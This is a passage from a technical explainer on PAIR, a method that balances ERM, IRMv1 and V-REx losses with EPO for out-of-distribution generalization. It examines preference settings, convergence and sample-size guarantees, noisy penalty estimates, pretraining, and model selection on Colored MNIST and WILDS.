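At the switch between phases in the modified two-bit task, the ERM predictor has a coefficient of 0.69 on shape and 0.25 on colour, and its ERM gradient is zero. With Chen and colleagues' usual preference, $(1, 10^{10}, 10^{12})$, the products are about 0.16, 35,000 and 30 million. The linear program in EPO puts all the weight on V-REx, and the first step raises the coefficient on shape and lowers the one on colour, which moves both towards the invariant predictor. The IRMv1 gradient would have lowered both coefficients, and MGDA would have left them unchanged.

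Chen and colleagues recorded the weights during training on both versions of Colored MNIST and describe three stages. In the initial descent phase, the ERM loss has all the weight because it is the only loss used. Early in the balance phase, the penalties get high weights while the ERM loss keeps a substantial one. Near the front, the penalties again get high weights, which Chen and colleagues interpret as building invariance into the features.

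These trajectories show that the weights adapt, but they do not establish that the adaptation helps. A weighted sum whose penalty weights follow a schedule could approximate the same pattern. Comparing EPO with such a schedule would separate the benefit of changing the weights from the benefit of choosing them with EPO. Chen and colleagues' main comparison instead uses an ERM phase followed by fixed penalty weights.

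### What the convergence statement guarantees

Chen and colleagues state an informal convergence theorem for the balance phase, based on Mahapatra and Rajan's analysis. At each training step, any step size below some $\eta_0$ gives losses inside an admissible set. This set contains the losses of the exact solution and shrinks as training continues, so they conclude that the losses converge to those of the exact solution.

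The admissible set consists of all attainable loss vectors whose products do not exceed the current largest product. The theorem therefore implies that the largest product never rises. In the worked step, it fell from 1.0 to 0.96.

This alone does not guarantee convergence to the exact solution. If the largest product stalled at 0.9, the sets would stop shrinking while they still contained many other points. Ruling this out requires a proof that the update vanishes only at an exact solution. Mahapatra and Rajan proved such a result in 2021 for training that starts on the front, but with the quadratic program and a different adjustment direction from the one in PAIR. The later version of their paper adds that convergence is then linear, meaning the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step.

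The analysis also assumes conditions that IRMX does not always meet. In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Mahapatra and Rajan claim convergence for any differentiable losses, but their 2021 proof that the largest product never rises assumes that the gradients are linearly independent. This assumption fails at a fully trained ERM predictor, where $g_1 = 0$ and the balance phase begins, and wherever a penalty is exactly zero, because its gradient is then zero too. Mahapatra and Rajan note that some points with dependent gradients still satisfy their lemma, so the algorithm does not necessarily fail when the assumption does. The theory also assumes exact losses and gradients, whereas PAIR estimates them from small batches.

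The Pareto front may not contain a point with the preferred ratio of losses. In that case, EPO searches for a point with that ratio on the boundary of the attainable losses, although such a point can be dominated. If no boundary point has the preferred ratio, EPO searches for the boundary point whose ratio is closest.

Even a solution that satisfies the preferences exactly may be only locally Pareto optimal. This happens for the predictors $f = uX_1$ with the ERM loss and the IRMv1 penalty at preferences $(1, 10^{10})$. The products of preference and loss are equal about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ from the invariant predictor, $u = 0.8$, but also at $u = 6 \times 10^{-6}$, next to the zero predictor, where the average loss is 0.5. Raising $u$ there lowers the average loss but raises the penalty, so no small change improves both and EPO stays there. Starting from $u = 0.1$, small EPO steps lead to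 this poor solution, as would a strong fixed weight. PAIR avoids it by training with ERM first.

### The dispute over specialised solvers

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have long debated whether such solvers are worth the extra computation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* that minimising the average loss often leads to much worse performance on each task than training separately, and identified conflicting gradients as a major cause.

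Mahapatra and Rajan's experiments support the same conclusion. They used three image datasets in which each picture contains two items to classify, and trained a small network for five preferences. EPO had higher accuracy on each task than the sector method of *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* in every run, and the weighted sum did worse than both. They attribute the weighted sum's lower accuracy to opposing gradients, which partly cancel in a fixed sum and make its updates smaller. Every method used the same learning rate and number of epochs, so a higher learning rate or longer training might have closed some of the gap.

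Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested a more carefully trained baseline that adds up the task losses and uses standard regularization and stabilization techniques from single-task learning. It matched or beat complex multi-task optimizers in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings, without the extra memory and running time needed to compute a separate gradient for each task. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many specialized optimizers work partly as regularizers, which would explain why ordinary regularization can replace them.

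This result is a reason to be wary of weak baselines, but it does not transfer directly to IRMX. The losses in multi-task learning are usually errors on different tasks, and adding them with equal weights is a reasonable starting point. In the modified two-bit task, however, the weighted sum is lower for the invariant predictor than for the IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor only if the V-REx weight exceeds about 300. Weighted-sum IRMX therefore depends on tuning, unlike the baseline of Kurin and colleagues. Multi-task tests also usually measure performance on data like the training data, where lower training losses tend to mean better performance. IRMX allows a higher average training loss with the aim of performing better on data unlike the training data.

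A fair test compares PAIR with a weighted sum that has the same ERM phase, well-chosen penalty weights and a comparable tuning budget. Chen and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind on Colored MNIST and two larger datasets and report an advantage for PAIR-o. If the advantage holds up, the most likely explanations are that PAIR-o reaches a good solution more easily and needs less tuning, since a weighted sum with large fixed weights can also approach the ideal solution.

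### Newer preference-guided solvers

Some later methods avoid EPO's need for a separate training run for each preference. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a survey, describes Pareto hypernetworks, which build on EPO and train one network to output the weights of another. After training, the user supplies a preference vector and gets a matching model. The survey cautions that this approach makes training harder. Another survey, *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), notes that preferences fixed in advance may yield poorly spread solutions when the shape of the Pareto front is unknown.

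*FERERO* (Chen, Saif and colleagues, 2024) treats preferences as constraints that are linear in the losses. EPO's requirement that $p_1 L_1 = p_2 L_2$ fits this form. So does an upper limit on a penalty, such as $L_{\mathrm{VREx}} \le 10^{-4}$, which is closer to the tolerances in the PAIR paper than a fixed ratio is. FERERO also has a stochastic-gradient version and does not need separate subproblems for different stages of constraint satisfaction.

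*Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) changes the loss weights gradually. In its simplest setting, the weights start equal, and each step multiplies them by positive factors:

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \frac{\beta_i\, e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j \beta_j\, e^{\eta r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is a score for loss $i$ and $\eta$ is here the step size for the weights. With the product $p_i L_i$ as the score, this would be a smoother form of Tchebycheff scaling. No weight ever reaches zero, so a loss that briefly stops being the worst still influences the update, whereas EPO's linear program can drop it from one step to the next.

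## Setting the preferences between the losses

In PAIR, the preference vector determines how much average accuracy to give up for invariance. EPO searches for a point where the products $p_i L_i$ are equal, so the losses there are proportional to $1/p_1$, $1/p_2$ and $1/p_3$. Only the ratios between the preferences matter, so doubling all three changes nothing. A preference vector also matches at most one loss vector on the Pareto front, because if two different loss vectors had the same ratios, one would be lower on every loss and dominate the other.

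### What the default values require

Under the default preference of Chen and colleagues, $(1, 10^{10}, 10^{12})$, and with an average loss of 0.18, as for the invariant predictor in the modified two-bit task, the preferred point has

$$L_{\mathrm{IRM}} = \frac{0.18}{10^{10}} = 1.8 \times 10^{-11}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{VREx}} = \frac{0.18}{10^{12}} = 1.8 \times 10^{-13}.$$

With two environments, the second value means the risks differ by less than one millionth. This is close to minimising the average loss among only the predictors for which both penalties are zero. With exact losses, the preferred point in the modified task has a coefficient of about 0.000024 on colour, compared with 0.25 for the ERM predictor.

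A V-REx preference of $10^{12}$ is less extreme than it looks because a preference is not a weight. A weighted sum of the ERM loss and the V-REx penalty reaches the same colour coefficient at a V-REx weight of about 13 million. The penalty is quadratic in the colour coefficient, so the coefficient falls only as the inverse square root of the preference. A V-REx preference of $10^8$ would still keep the coefficient down to 0.0024.

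A useful preference also has a lower limit. In the modified task, the ERM predictor's average loss is 45,000 times its IRMv1 penalty and 5,200 times its V-REx penalty, so preferences below these ratios specify larger penalties than ERM training already gives. In the original task, the ratios are only about 60 and 83.

Mahapatra and Rajan also define a weaker requirement, that a loss with a larger preference must be no larger than a loss with a smaller preference. The ERM predictor in the original task already meets this requirement for the default vector, since its average loss is the largest of the three losses and its V-REx penalty is the smallest. The order of the default preferences would therefore not be enough to remove colour without their particular sizes.

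### The ideal preference

Chen and colleagues define the ideal preference as the inverse of each loss at the desired predictor $f^*$:

$$p^* = \left(\frac{1}{L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f^*)},\; \frac{1}{L_{\mathrm{IRM}}(f^*)},\; \frac{1}{L_{\mathrm{VREx}}(f^*)}\right).$$

Each product is then 1 at $f^*$. The definition is hard to use because it requires the losses of the predictor that training is supposed to find. It also gives infinite entries for the two penalties in the two-bit environments with exact losses, because those penalties are zero.

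On a finite sample the entries are finite, and we can estimate them in the two-bit problem. With $n$ examples in each of the two modified environments, sampling noise gives the invariant predictor an expected IRMv1 penalty of about $0.46/n$ and an expected V-REx penalty of about $0.115/n$. For $n = 25{,}000$, inverting these values gives a relative preference of roughly $(1, 9{,}800, 39{,}000)$. The default V-REx preference is about 26 million times larger and would match the expected penalty only with 640 billion examples per environment.

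Lowering a penalty far below its sampling noise means fitting that noise. With 25,000 examples per environment, the invariant predictor's two measured risks typically differ by about 0.004. A colour coefficient of 0.12 with the right sign, half that of the ERM predictor, closes this gap. The invariant predictor therefore cannot be expected to have the losses that the default values describe. In practice, these values keep pushing the penalties down until training stops, so the length of training and the learning rate also affect the compromise between the losses. If the label noise differs between environments, this pressure leads away from the invariant predictor even with unlimited data, as the earlier regression example showed.

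### Rules for choosing the values

Chen and colleagues recommend that users with no earlier runs set much larger preferences for the penalties than for the ERM loss. They argue that the theoretical conditions behind such penalties rarely hold exactly, so a low penalty may be necessary for good performance in new environments but is not sufficient. They give V-REx the larger preference of the two penalties because they consider it easier to optimise. They would also favour a penalty that performs better when used alone.

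The sampling calculation supports this rule's larger preference for V-REx than for IRMv1, but not the size of the gap. The invariant predictor's expected V-REx penalty is a quarter of its IRMv1 penalty, so the ideal V-REx preference is about 4 times the IRMv1 preference, not the default 100 times.

A user with earlier runs can start from the ratios between the losses at the end of training. Chen and colleagues expect a better optimizer to reach lower penalties for the same average loss, so they raise the observed ratios, by a factor of 100 in their model-selection experiments. For example, if a run ends with an average loss of 0.2 and a V-REx penalty of $10^{-4}$, the observed ratio is 2,000 and the new preference is 200,000. This rule takes the scale of the losses from the data, but it depends on the solution the earlier run reached. If that run ended near the zero predictor, its penalties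 are tiny and the resulting preferences are very large.

Chen and colleagues also tried other preferences in a regression test where $Y = \sin(X_1) + 1$ and $X_2$ is spurious. They compared six vectors, and these four had lower validation losses than the other two:

- $(1, 10^4, 10^{12})$
- $(1, 10^8, 10^4)$
- $(1, 10^4, 10^4)$
- $(1, 10^8, 10^8)$

Only the first of the four gives V-REx the larger preference. The labels in this test contain no noise, so a predictor that matches the true function has zero average loss as well as zero penalties. Its products of preference and loss are then all zero for any preferences, which may be why such different vectors worked. The test is therefore little help in choosing preferences for noisy data.

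The same heuristic led to different orders of preference for other penalties. When Chen and colleagues combined IRMv1 with Fishr, which penalizes differences between environments in the variance of the gradients, they gave Fishr a preference of $10^{12}$ and IRMv1 $10^8$ because they expected the Fishr penalty to be smaller. With several other penalties, they gave IRMv1 $10^{12}$ and the other penalty $10^8$. They suspect that each added penalty takes the chosen preference vector further from the ideal one, since the user has to guess one more ratio.

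### The values for WILDS

For the six WILDS datasets, Chen and colleagues kept the V-REx preference at $10^{12}$ and varied the IRMv1 preference from its default by factors of 100.

| Dataset | Task | Preference (ERM, IRMv1, V-REx) | Factor $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | tumours in tissue images | $(1, 10^{12}, 10^{12})$ | 1 |
| CivilComments | toxic online comments | $(1, 10^{8}, 10^{12})$ | $10^{-4}$ |
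| FMoW | land use in satellite images | $(1, 10^{12}, 10^{12})$ | 1 |
| iWildCam | animal species in photographs | $(1, 10^{10}, 10^{12})$ | $10^{-2}$ |
| PovertyMap | wealth from satellite images | $(1, 10^{8}, 10^{12})$ | $10^{-2}$ |
| RxRx1 | genetic treatments in cell images | $(1, 10^{8}, 10^{12})$ | 1 |

Only iWildCam kept the default preference vector. The final vectors follow no obvious pattern by type of data, since the IRMv1 preferences for the two satellite datasets differ by a factor of 10,000.

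The last column matters because the preference alone does not determine the product that EPO uses. EPO requires non-negative losses, but an unbiased estimate of the IRMv1 penalty from a small batch can be negative, so Chen and colleagues multiply negative estimates by $-C$. On such a batch in CivilComments, the product is the size of the estimate times $10^8 \times 10^{-4}$, so the effective preference is $10^4$.

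Chen and colleagues' released code also has an option to add a large constant to the IRMv1 penalty instead. The constant changes the ratio between the losses but not the penalty's gradient. With a preference of $10^{10}$ and a constant of 0.001, a penalty of zero still gives a product of ten million, so EPO would treat a fully satisfied penalty as far above its preferred level.

### The sensitivity test

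Chen and colleagues varied the preferences for IRMv1 and V-REx on both versions of Colored MNIST, with the learning rate fixed at 0.01 and the ERM phase at 150 epochs. They report that performance stayed high as long as the relative preferences were "within a reasonable scale". They also see the results as support for giving V-REx the larger preference.

The two-bit problem suggests why large changes can have little effect. In EPO, the adjustment direction satisfies $\sum_i a_i L_i = 0$. When the preferences for the penalties are very large, the ERM loss contributes almost nothing to this sum, which leaves

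$$\frac{a_{\mathrm{IRM}}}{a_{\mathrm{VREx}}} \approx -\frac{L_{\mathrm{VREx}}}{L_{\mathrm{IRM}}}.$$

The preferences no longer appear in the ratio, so they don't affect the balance between the two adjustments. They still determine which penalty has the larger product, and therefore which one EPO is meant to lower.

In the modified task, the V-REx product is about 30 million at the start of the balance phase. It is the largest product under all three IRMv1 preferences in the WILDS table, which give IRMv1 products between about 350 and 3.5 million, so the first step is the same in all three cases. The paths separate only when the IRMv1 product overtakes the V-REx product. With equal preferences, this happens as soon as the IRMv1 penalty exceeds the V-REx penalty, and under the default, when it is 100 times the V-REx penalty.

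This robustness is convenient because a user can set the preferences wrong by several orders of magnitude without much harm. But it also means the preference vector gives little control over the compromise in this range. *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* warns that Tchebycheff scaling ignores the other tasks when one has a relatively high priority, and EPO's first step here likewise uses only the V-REx gradient.

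### Signs of a poor choice in the training losses

The modified two-bit task shows what different mistakes look like in the three losses.

| Preferences | Predictor approached | $L_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ | $L_{\mathrm{IRM}}$ | $L_{\mathrm{VREx}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties too low | ERM | 0.156 | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| IRMv1 high, V-REx too low | IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ | 0.159 | 0 | $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
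| Both high, exact losses | Invariant | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Both too high for the sample | Near zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the IRMv1 and V-REx preferences are both too low, the losses barely move when the balance phase begins. The ERM objective has the largest product of preference and loss, but its gradient is already zero, so EPO stays at the ERM predictor. If only the V-REx preference is too low, the IRMv1 penalty falls while the V-REx penalty rises.

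Preferences that are too high for the sample can raise the average loss towards that of a constant prediction. In the earlier sample with measured label noise of 0.095 and 0.105, a predictor $c\,X_1$ has a V-REx penalty of $0.0001\,c^2$. Meeting the default V-REx preference requires $c \approx 0.00007$, which is almost the zero predictor, while a preference of about 2,800 would leave $c$ at 0.8. A more flexible model can equalise the risks in other ways, such as by using colour, so its average loss need not rise this far.

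Small penalties alone are therefore not evidence of a good choice. A user should compare the average loss with that of ERM and that of a constant prediction, whose loss is 0.5 here and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for logistic loss with balanced classes. Some increase over the ERM loss is normal, but the training losses do not show how large it should be.

### The sample-size theorem

Since nobody knows the ideal preference and the losses come from a sample, Chen and colleagues analyse a version of the problem that allows some error. They minimise the average loss among predictors whose products are equal up to a tolerance $\epsilon$:

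$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |p_i L_i(f) - p_j L_j(f)| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for all } i \ne j.$$

Let $f_\epsilon$ be a solution with exact losses and $\hat f_\epsilon$ a solution with losses measured on the training sample. The theorem assumes a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of predictors and a positive margin

$$\delta = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F},\, i \ne j} \Big|\, |p_i L_i(f) - p_j L_j(f)| - \epsilon \,\Big|,$$

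which means that no predictor lies too close to the edge of the tolerance. Let $p_{\max}$ be the largest preference, $L_{\max}$ a bound on the losses, and $k$ the number of losses. If the number of training examples satisfies

$$N \ge \frac{32\, L_{\max}^2\, p_{\max}^2}{\delta^2} \log\frac{2k|\mathcal{F}|}{\gamma},$$

then with probability at least $1 - \gamma$,

$$L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f_\epsilon) \le L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(\hat f_\epsilon) \le L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f_\epsilon) + \frac{\delta}{2p_{\max}}.$$

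The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can be from its expectation. With this many examples, every measured loss of every predictor is within $\delta/(4p_{\max})$ of its exact value. The difference between two products then changes by at most $\delta/2$, which is less than the margin. So a predictor meets the tolerance on the sample if and only if it does so with exact losses, and the two problems have the same candidates. Measuring the average loss of these candidates adds an error of at most $\delta/(2p_{\max})$.

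The guarantee covers average loss on the training distribution, not loss in a new environment. It applies to an exact solution of the constrained problem, which EPO may not find. Chen and colleagues connect the guarantee to the desired predictor by assuming that the preference is ideal.

The proof also requires each penalty to be the expectation of a bounded loss on single examples. Chen and colleagues state that IRMv1 and V-REx generally satisfy this, but neither does. If a penalty were such an expectation, its value on an equal mixture of two data distributions would be the average of its values on each. Suppose a predictor's risks in two environments are 0.1 and 0.3 under one distribution, and 0.3 and 0.1 under another. The V-REx penalty is 0.01 under each, but after mixing, both risks are 0.2 and the penalty is zero. The IRMv1 penalty fails in the same way when the derivatives have opposite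 signs under the two distributions. A different proof could handle these penalties, for example by first bounding the error in each environment's risk and derivative, but the stated sample size would change.

Even if we accept the assumption, the default preferences make the result too weak to be useful. Take a million examples, losses of at most 1 and a logarithm of 20, which corresponds to about four million predictors at 95% confidence. The smallest margin that the theorem allows is

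$$\delta = 10^{12} \sqrt{\frac{32 \times 20}{10^6}} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{10}.$$

A predictor can meet the tolerance only if $\epsilon$ is at least as large as $\delta$. Dividing by the V-REx preference gives a tolerance of at least 0.025 on the variance of the risks. The ERM predictor's V-REx penalty is only 0.0026 in the original two-bit task and 0.00003 in the modified one. Any tolerance that admits the invariant predictor therefore admits the ERM predictor too, and the ERM predictor is the better solution to the constrained problem because its average loss is lower. In the original task, the theorem's guarantee would apply to a predictor whose loss in the flipped environment is 0.985.

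Separating these two predictors would take about 370 million examples in the original task and 2.8 trillion in the modified one. The bound is even weaker for neural networks. For a network with 100,000 parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, the natural logarithm of the number of possible parameter settings is about 2.2 million. With a million examples, the tolerance on the variance then exceeds 8, although no loss is larger than 1.

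The theorem's bound is loose for the invariant predictor, because the sampling error of a variance shrinks faster with sample size when the true variance is zero. With 500,000 examples in each modified environment, that predictor's expected V-REx penalty is about $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$. This is far below 0.025, but still more than a million times the $1.8 \times 10^{-13}$ set by the default preference.

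## Training a neural network this way and choosing which version to keep

PAIR first trains with ERM alone, then takes balance steps on a batch from every environment. This leaves open several practical choices that affect the result, partly because small batches give noisy losses and gradients.

### How long to pretrain

Pretraining matters because the penalties are hard to minimise from a random start. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine out-of-distribution methods on the original Colored MNIST after 0 to 250 epochs of ERM pretraining. Even though they chose the best of five penalty weights by test accuracy, every method failed without pretraining. From a random start, IRMv1 reached 54.0% and V-REx 53.1%, little better than guessing. After ERM pretraining, the two methods reached 68.9% and 69.3%.

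Too much pretraining can also reduce performance by more than 20 percentage points. A likely cause is memorisation, which brings all three losses close to zero before the balance phase begins.

Chen and colleagues searched the same range of 0 to 250 pretraining epochs on Colored MNIST, and their released commands use 150. They report that PAIR is less sensitive to this number than IRMv1. On WILDS, they took the length of pretraining from Fish, an earlier method that aligns the gradients of different environments. At the listed batch sizes, this ranges from about one pass through the data on Camelyon17 to 32 passes on the much smaller PovertyMap. For a new dataset, a sensible point to stop pretraining is when accuracy on held-out data from the training environments levels off, because further training mostly adds memorisation.

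### Switching from Adam to SGD

On Colored MNIST, Chen and colleagues pretrain with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradients. For the balance phase they switch to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a momentum of 0.9, because Adam can change the direction EPO calculates.

Adam can turn an update that lowers a loss into one that raises it. Suppose EPO returns the update $d = (0.01, 1)$ for a model with two parameters, and one of the losses has the gradient $g = (-5, 0.1)$. A step against $d$ lowers this loss, since $d \cdot g = -0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05$ is positive. On its first step, Adam rescales both entries to the same size and steps against $(1, 1)$ instead. The product with $g$ is then $-4.9$, so the loss rises. Momentum causes a milder version of the same problem because it mixes in updates from earlier steps.

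SGD needs a larger learning rate here. Chen and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.1, compared with 0.001 for Adam. But switching from Adam to SGD may not be essential, because in their general settings for WILDS they list Adam for five of the six datasets and mention no change of optimizer.

The learning rate also complicates a test of whether the penalties can keep a network at a good solution. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou started six methods from a network that had learned only the digit's shape, and gave each the largest penalty weight in their search. All six drifted towards using colour. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with SGD. On the modified task, IRMv1 and weighted-sum IRMX still drifted, but V-REx and PAIR did not. However, they used a learning rate of 0.001, well below the rates they normally use for PAIR. Since EPO's weights add up to 1, PAIR would move slowly from any starting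 point at that rate, so the result is only weak evidence that PAIR keeps a network at the invariant solution.

### Which gradients to compute

EPO needs a separate gradient for each loss. For DenseNet-121, the network used on Camelyon17, that means three vectors of about seven million numbers at every step. Chen and colleagues instead solve for the loss weights using only the last layer's gradients. That layer has about 2,000 parameters in DenseNet-121. They then apply these weights when updating the whole network. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was about the same as with full gradients.

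The last layer is a reasonable choice because its gradients contain what the IRMv1 penalty measures. If the output is $w \cdot \varphi(X)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial R_e(s\, w \cdot \varphi)}{\partial s}\Big|_{s=1} = w \cdot \nabla_w R_e(w \cdot \varphi).$$

The left-hand side is the derivative that IRMv1 squares, so it is zero whenever the last layer's gradient is zero in that environment.

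The shortcut weakens EPO's guarantee. The linear program keeps changes to the last layer from raising the worst loss, but changes to the featurizer can still raise it.

Freezing the featurizer after pretraining saves more memory and removes this gap, because the last layer's gradient is then the full gradient. Chen and colleagues froze it on iWildCam and RxRx1, where each step uses batches from ten environments. However, the balance phase can then change only how much the last layer relies on each existing feature, and cannot create a stable feature that pretraining missed.

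### Estimating the IRMv1 penalty

Squaring a noisy estimate gives a value that is too high on average. Let $g$ be the true derivative in one environment, and let $\hat g$ be its average over a batch of $n$ examples. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the derivative across single examples, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For the invariant predictor in the modified two-bit task, $g = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.23$. With batches of 32, the plain estimate of its penalty over both environments therefore averages 0.0144, although the true penalty is zero. The ERM predictor's true penalty is 0.0000035.

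This bias is harmful because it differs between predictors. $\sigma^2$ shrinks as the outputs get smaller and is zero for the zero predictor. In a weighted sum of the ERM loss and the plain estimate, the zero predictor has a lower total loss than the invariant one once the IRMv1 weight exceeds about 22, whereas no weight has this effect with exact losses.

Two independent batches from the same environment remove the bias. Their estimates $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ have independent errors, so

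$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1 \hat g_2] = \mathbb{E}[\hat g_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g_2] = g^2.$$

The product is negative whenever the two estimates have opposite signs. If we split the 32 examples into two halves, this happens half the time at the invariant predictor. A negative loss is a problem for EPO, which takes the logarithm of each loss's share of the total.

Each of Chen and colleagues' two workarounds has a cost:

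- **Adding a large constant** distorts the ratio between the losses, as the earlier example with a constant of 0.001 showed.
- **Multiplying negative values by $-C$**, with $C$ between $10^{-4}$ and 1, keeps the scale but brings back a bias. In the example, the adjusted product averages 0.0098 per environment when $C = 1$. This is higher than the 0.0072 from simply squaring the estimate from all 32 examples. When $C = 10^{-4}$ the average is 0.0049.

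Multiplying by $-C$ also reverses the gradient on the affected batches. When $C$ is very small, those batches contribute almost nothing to the IRMv1 gradient. Chen and colleagues warn that the multiplication can make training unstable, and they divide $C$ by 100 when it does. They used $C = 1$ on three of the six WILDS datasets, where the original bias may well have been the smaller problem.

### Noise in the variance penalty and in the weights

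Sampling noise also inflates the V-REx penalty. With batches of 32, the invariant predictor in the modified task has an average penalty of 0.0036, about 50 times the true penalty of the IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor. Multiplying two independent estimates of the risk difference would remove this bias too, but the product could be negative. Chen and colleagues describe the correction only for IRMv1.

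Sampling the environments adds more noise. iWildCam has 243 training locations, and each step uses ten of them, so the estimated variance also depends on which ten are sampled.

Even if the losses and gradients were unbiased, a multi-gradient solver's average update could still be biased, because its weights depend on the same noisy gradients that they multiply. In a fixed weighted sum, errors in the gradients cancel over many batches. MGDA, for example, uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If two losses both have a true gradient of 1, but noise makes the second gradient appear as 0 on half of the batches and as 2 on the other half, the update is 0 on half of the batches and 1 on the rest. It averages 0.5, whereas exact gradients would give 1. EPO calculates its weights differently, but they also depend on the batch. Chen and colleagues suspect that this bias, along with noise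 in the IRMv1 estimate, explains why PAIR gains less on some datasets, such as RxRx1.

Larger batches reduce all of these errors, but they may have drawbacks. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation* that small batches improved IRM training compared with several techniques for large-batch optimization. Large batches have an extra benefit in PAIR, because noise affects its objective weights as well as its gradients. A user could keep small batches for the gradients and calculate the weights from losses averaged over many recent batches, although Chen and colleagues do not test this.

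### Learning richer features first

Later work by some of PAIR's developers suggests that pretraining can limit how well the final model performs. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network on data modelled on the two-bit environments. It proves that ERM learns the stable and the spurious feature at the same time, but learns the spurious one faster if it is the better predictor. It also proves that IRMv1 training alone does not learn new features. The penalties can therefore do little to make the network rely on the digit's shape if it barely learned that shape during pretraining.

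Feature Augmented Training (FeAT) trains the network in rounds. Each round divides the training data into examples the current network classifies correctly and examples it gets wrong. It then trains the network to reduce the largest loss among the sets of wrongly classified examples, while keeping the loss low on the correctly classified ones. Training stops when a round yields no new predictive features.

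On the original Colored MNIST, the ERM predictor relies on colour, so it misclassifies the images whose colour contradicts the label. A colour rule is right on all of the correctly classified images and none of the misclassified ones, while a shape rule is right on 75% of each set. The network therefore has to learn shape to do well on both. On the modified task, ERM relies on shape, so the errors are the images whose shape contradicts the label, and the next round strengthens colour. FeAT thus provides a wider choice of features, but the penalties are still needed to identify the stable one.

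Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou proposed a similar method, Bonsai, in 2022. It trains a new network in each round, then trains a final network to reproduce the predictions of all the others. The table shows test accuracy on the original Colored MNIST from each starting point.

| Method | Random | ERM | Bonsai | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |

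Pretraining of any kind provides nearly all of the improvement. For these two penalties, frozen Bonsai features add a point or less over ERM pretraining, and when the features weren't frozen, IRMv1 did worse with Bonsai features than with ERM features. However, this task has only two relevant features, and ERM learns both. Richer features can help more on real images, and Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou report a substantial improvement on Camelyon17.

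In the notes to their released code, Chen and colleagues write that it "might be a bit hard" to tune a whole deep network with PAIR. They now advise users to pretrain with FeAT, freeze the featurizer and apply PAIR to the last layer only.

### Signs of trouble during training

The advice on $C$ in the following table comes from Chen and colleagues. The other rows follow from the calculations and experiments above.

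| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| EPO returns undefined values | Negative IRMv1 estimate | One of the two workarounds |
| Training becomes unstable early in the balance phase | $C$ too large | Lower $C$ by a factor of 100 |
| All three losses are near zero when the balance phase begins | Memorisation | Shorter pretraining |
| The losses barely move after the switch to SGD | Learning rate or penalty preferences too low | A rate of 0.01 to 0.1, then higher preferences |
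| The average loss approaches that of a constant prediction | Too little pretraining, or noisy penalties | Longer pretraining, then larger batches |
| The weights jump between losses from step to step | Batch noise, or losses close to their preferred ratio | Losses averaged over more data |
| The penalties fall but accuracy in a held-out environment does not rise | No stable feature in a frozen featurizer | Richer pretraining |

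### Why validation accuracy misleads

A training run produces many versions of a network, and a search over settings produces many runs. The usual rule is to keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out data. If that data comes from the training environments, the rule can select the kind of network the penalties are meant to prevent. On the original Colored MNIST, a network that predicts from colour has a validation accuracy of 85%, the average of 90% and 80% in the two training environments. A network that predicts from shape has 75%, so the rule selects the colour network, which is right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

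This conflict also appears in real data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that averaging over all the test data in standard benchmarks hid large, meaningful subsets in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data. The correlation between the two accuracies was as low as −0.9, and some subsets made up more than half of the test data. In chest X-ray diagnosis, models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions.

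Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method without a rule for selecting models is incomplete. Their DomainBed benchmark offers three rules, which Facebook's *model_selection.py* implements as follows:

- **Training-domain validation** averages the accuracy on held-out data from the training environments and picks the best combination of settings and training step.
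- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** repeats training with each training environment left out in turn. It picks the settings and step with the best average accuracy on the omitted environments, then uses the matching network trained on all of them.
- **Test-domain validation**, also called the oracle, uses held-out data from the test environment. It compares only the final version from each run, which limits how much the choice can exploit the test data.

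Leaving one environment out comes closest to the real task, but it needs an extra run for every training environment. It also fails with only two training environments, as in Colored MNIST. Each run then trains on a single environment, where the V-REx penalty is always zero and nothing distinguishes a stable feature from a spurious one. Test-domain validation avoids these problems but requires labelled test data, which users normally do not have.

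Zhang, Sharma and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen held-out environment can give a false sense of invariance, and they recommend testing in a varied set of environments. For example, if the test environment in the original Colored MNIST had a colour error rate of 0.25, the colour network and the shape network would both score 75%.

### How PAIR-s selects a model

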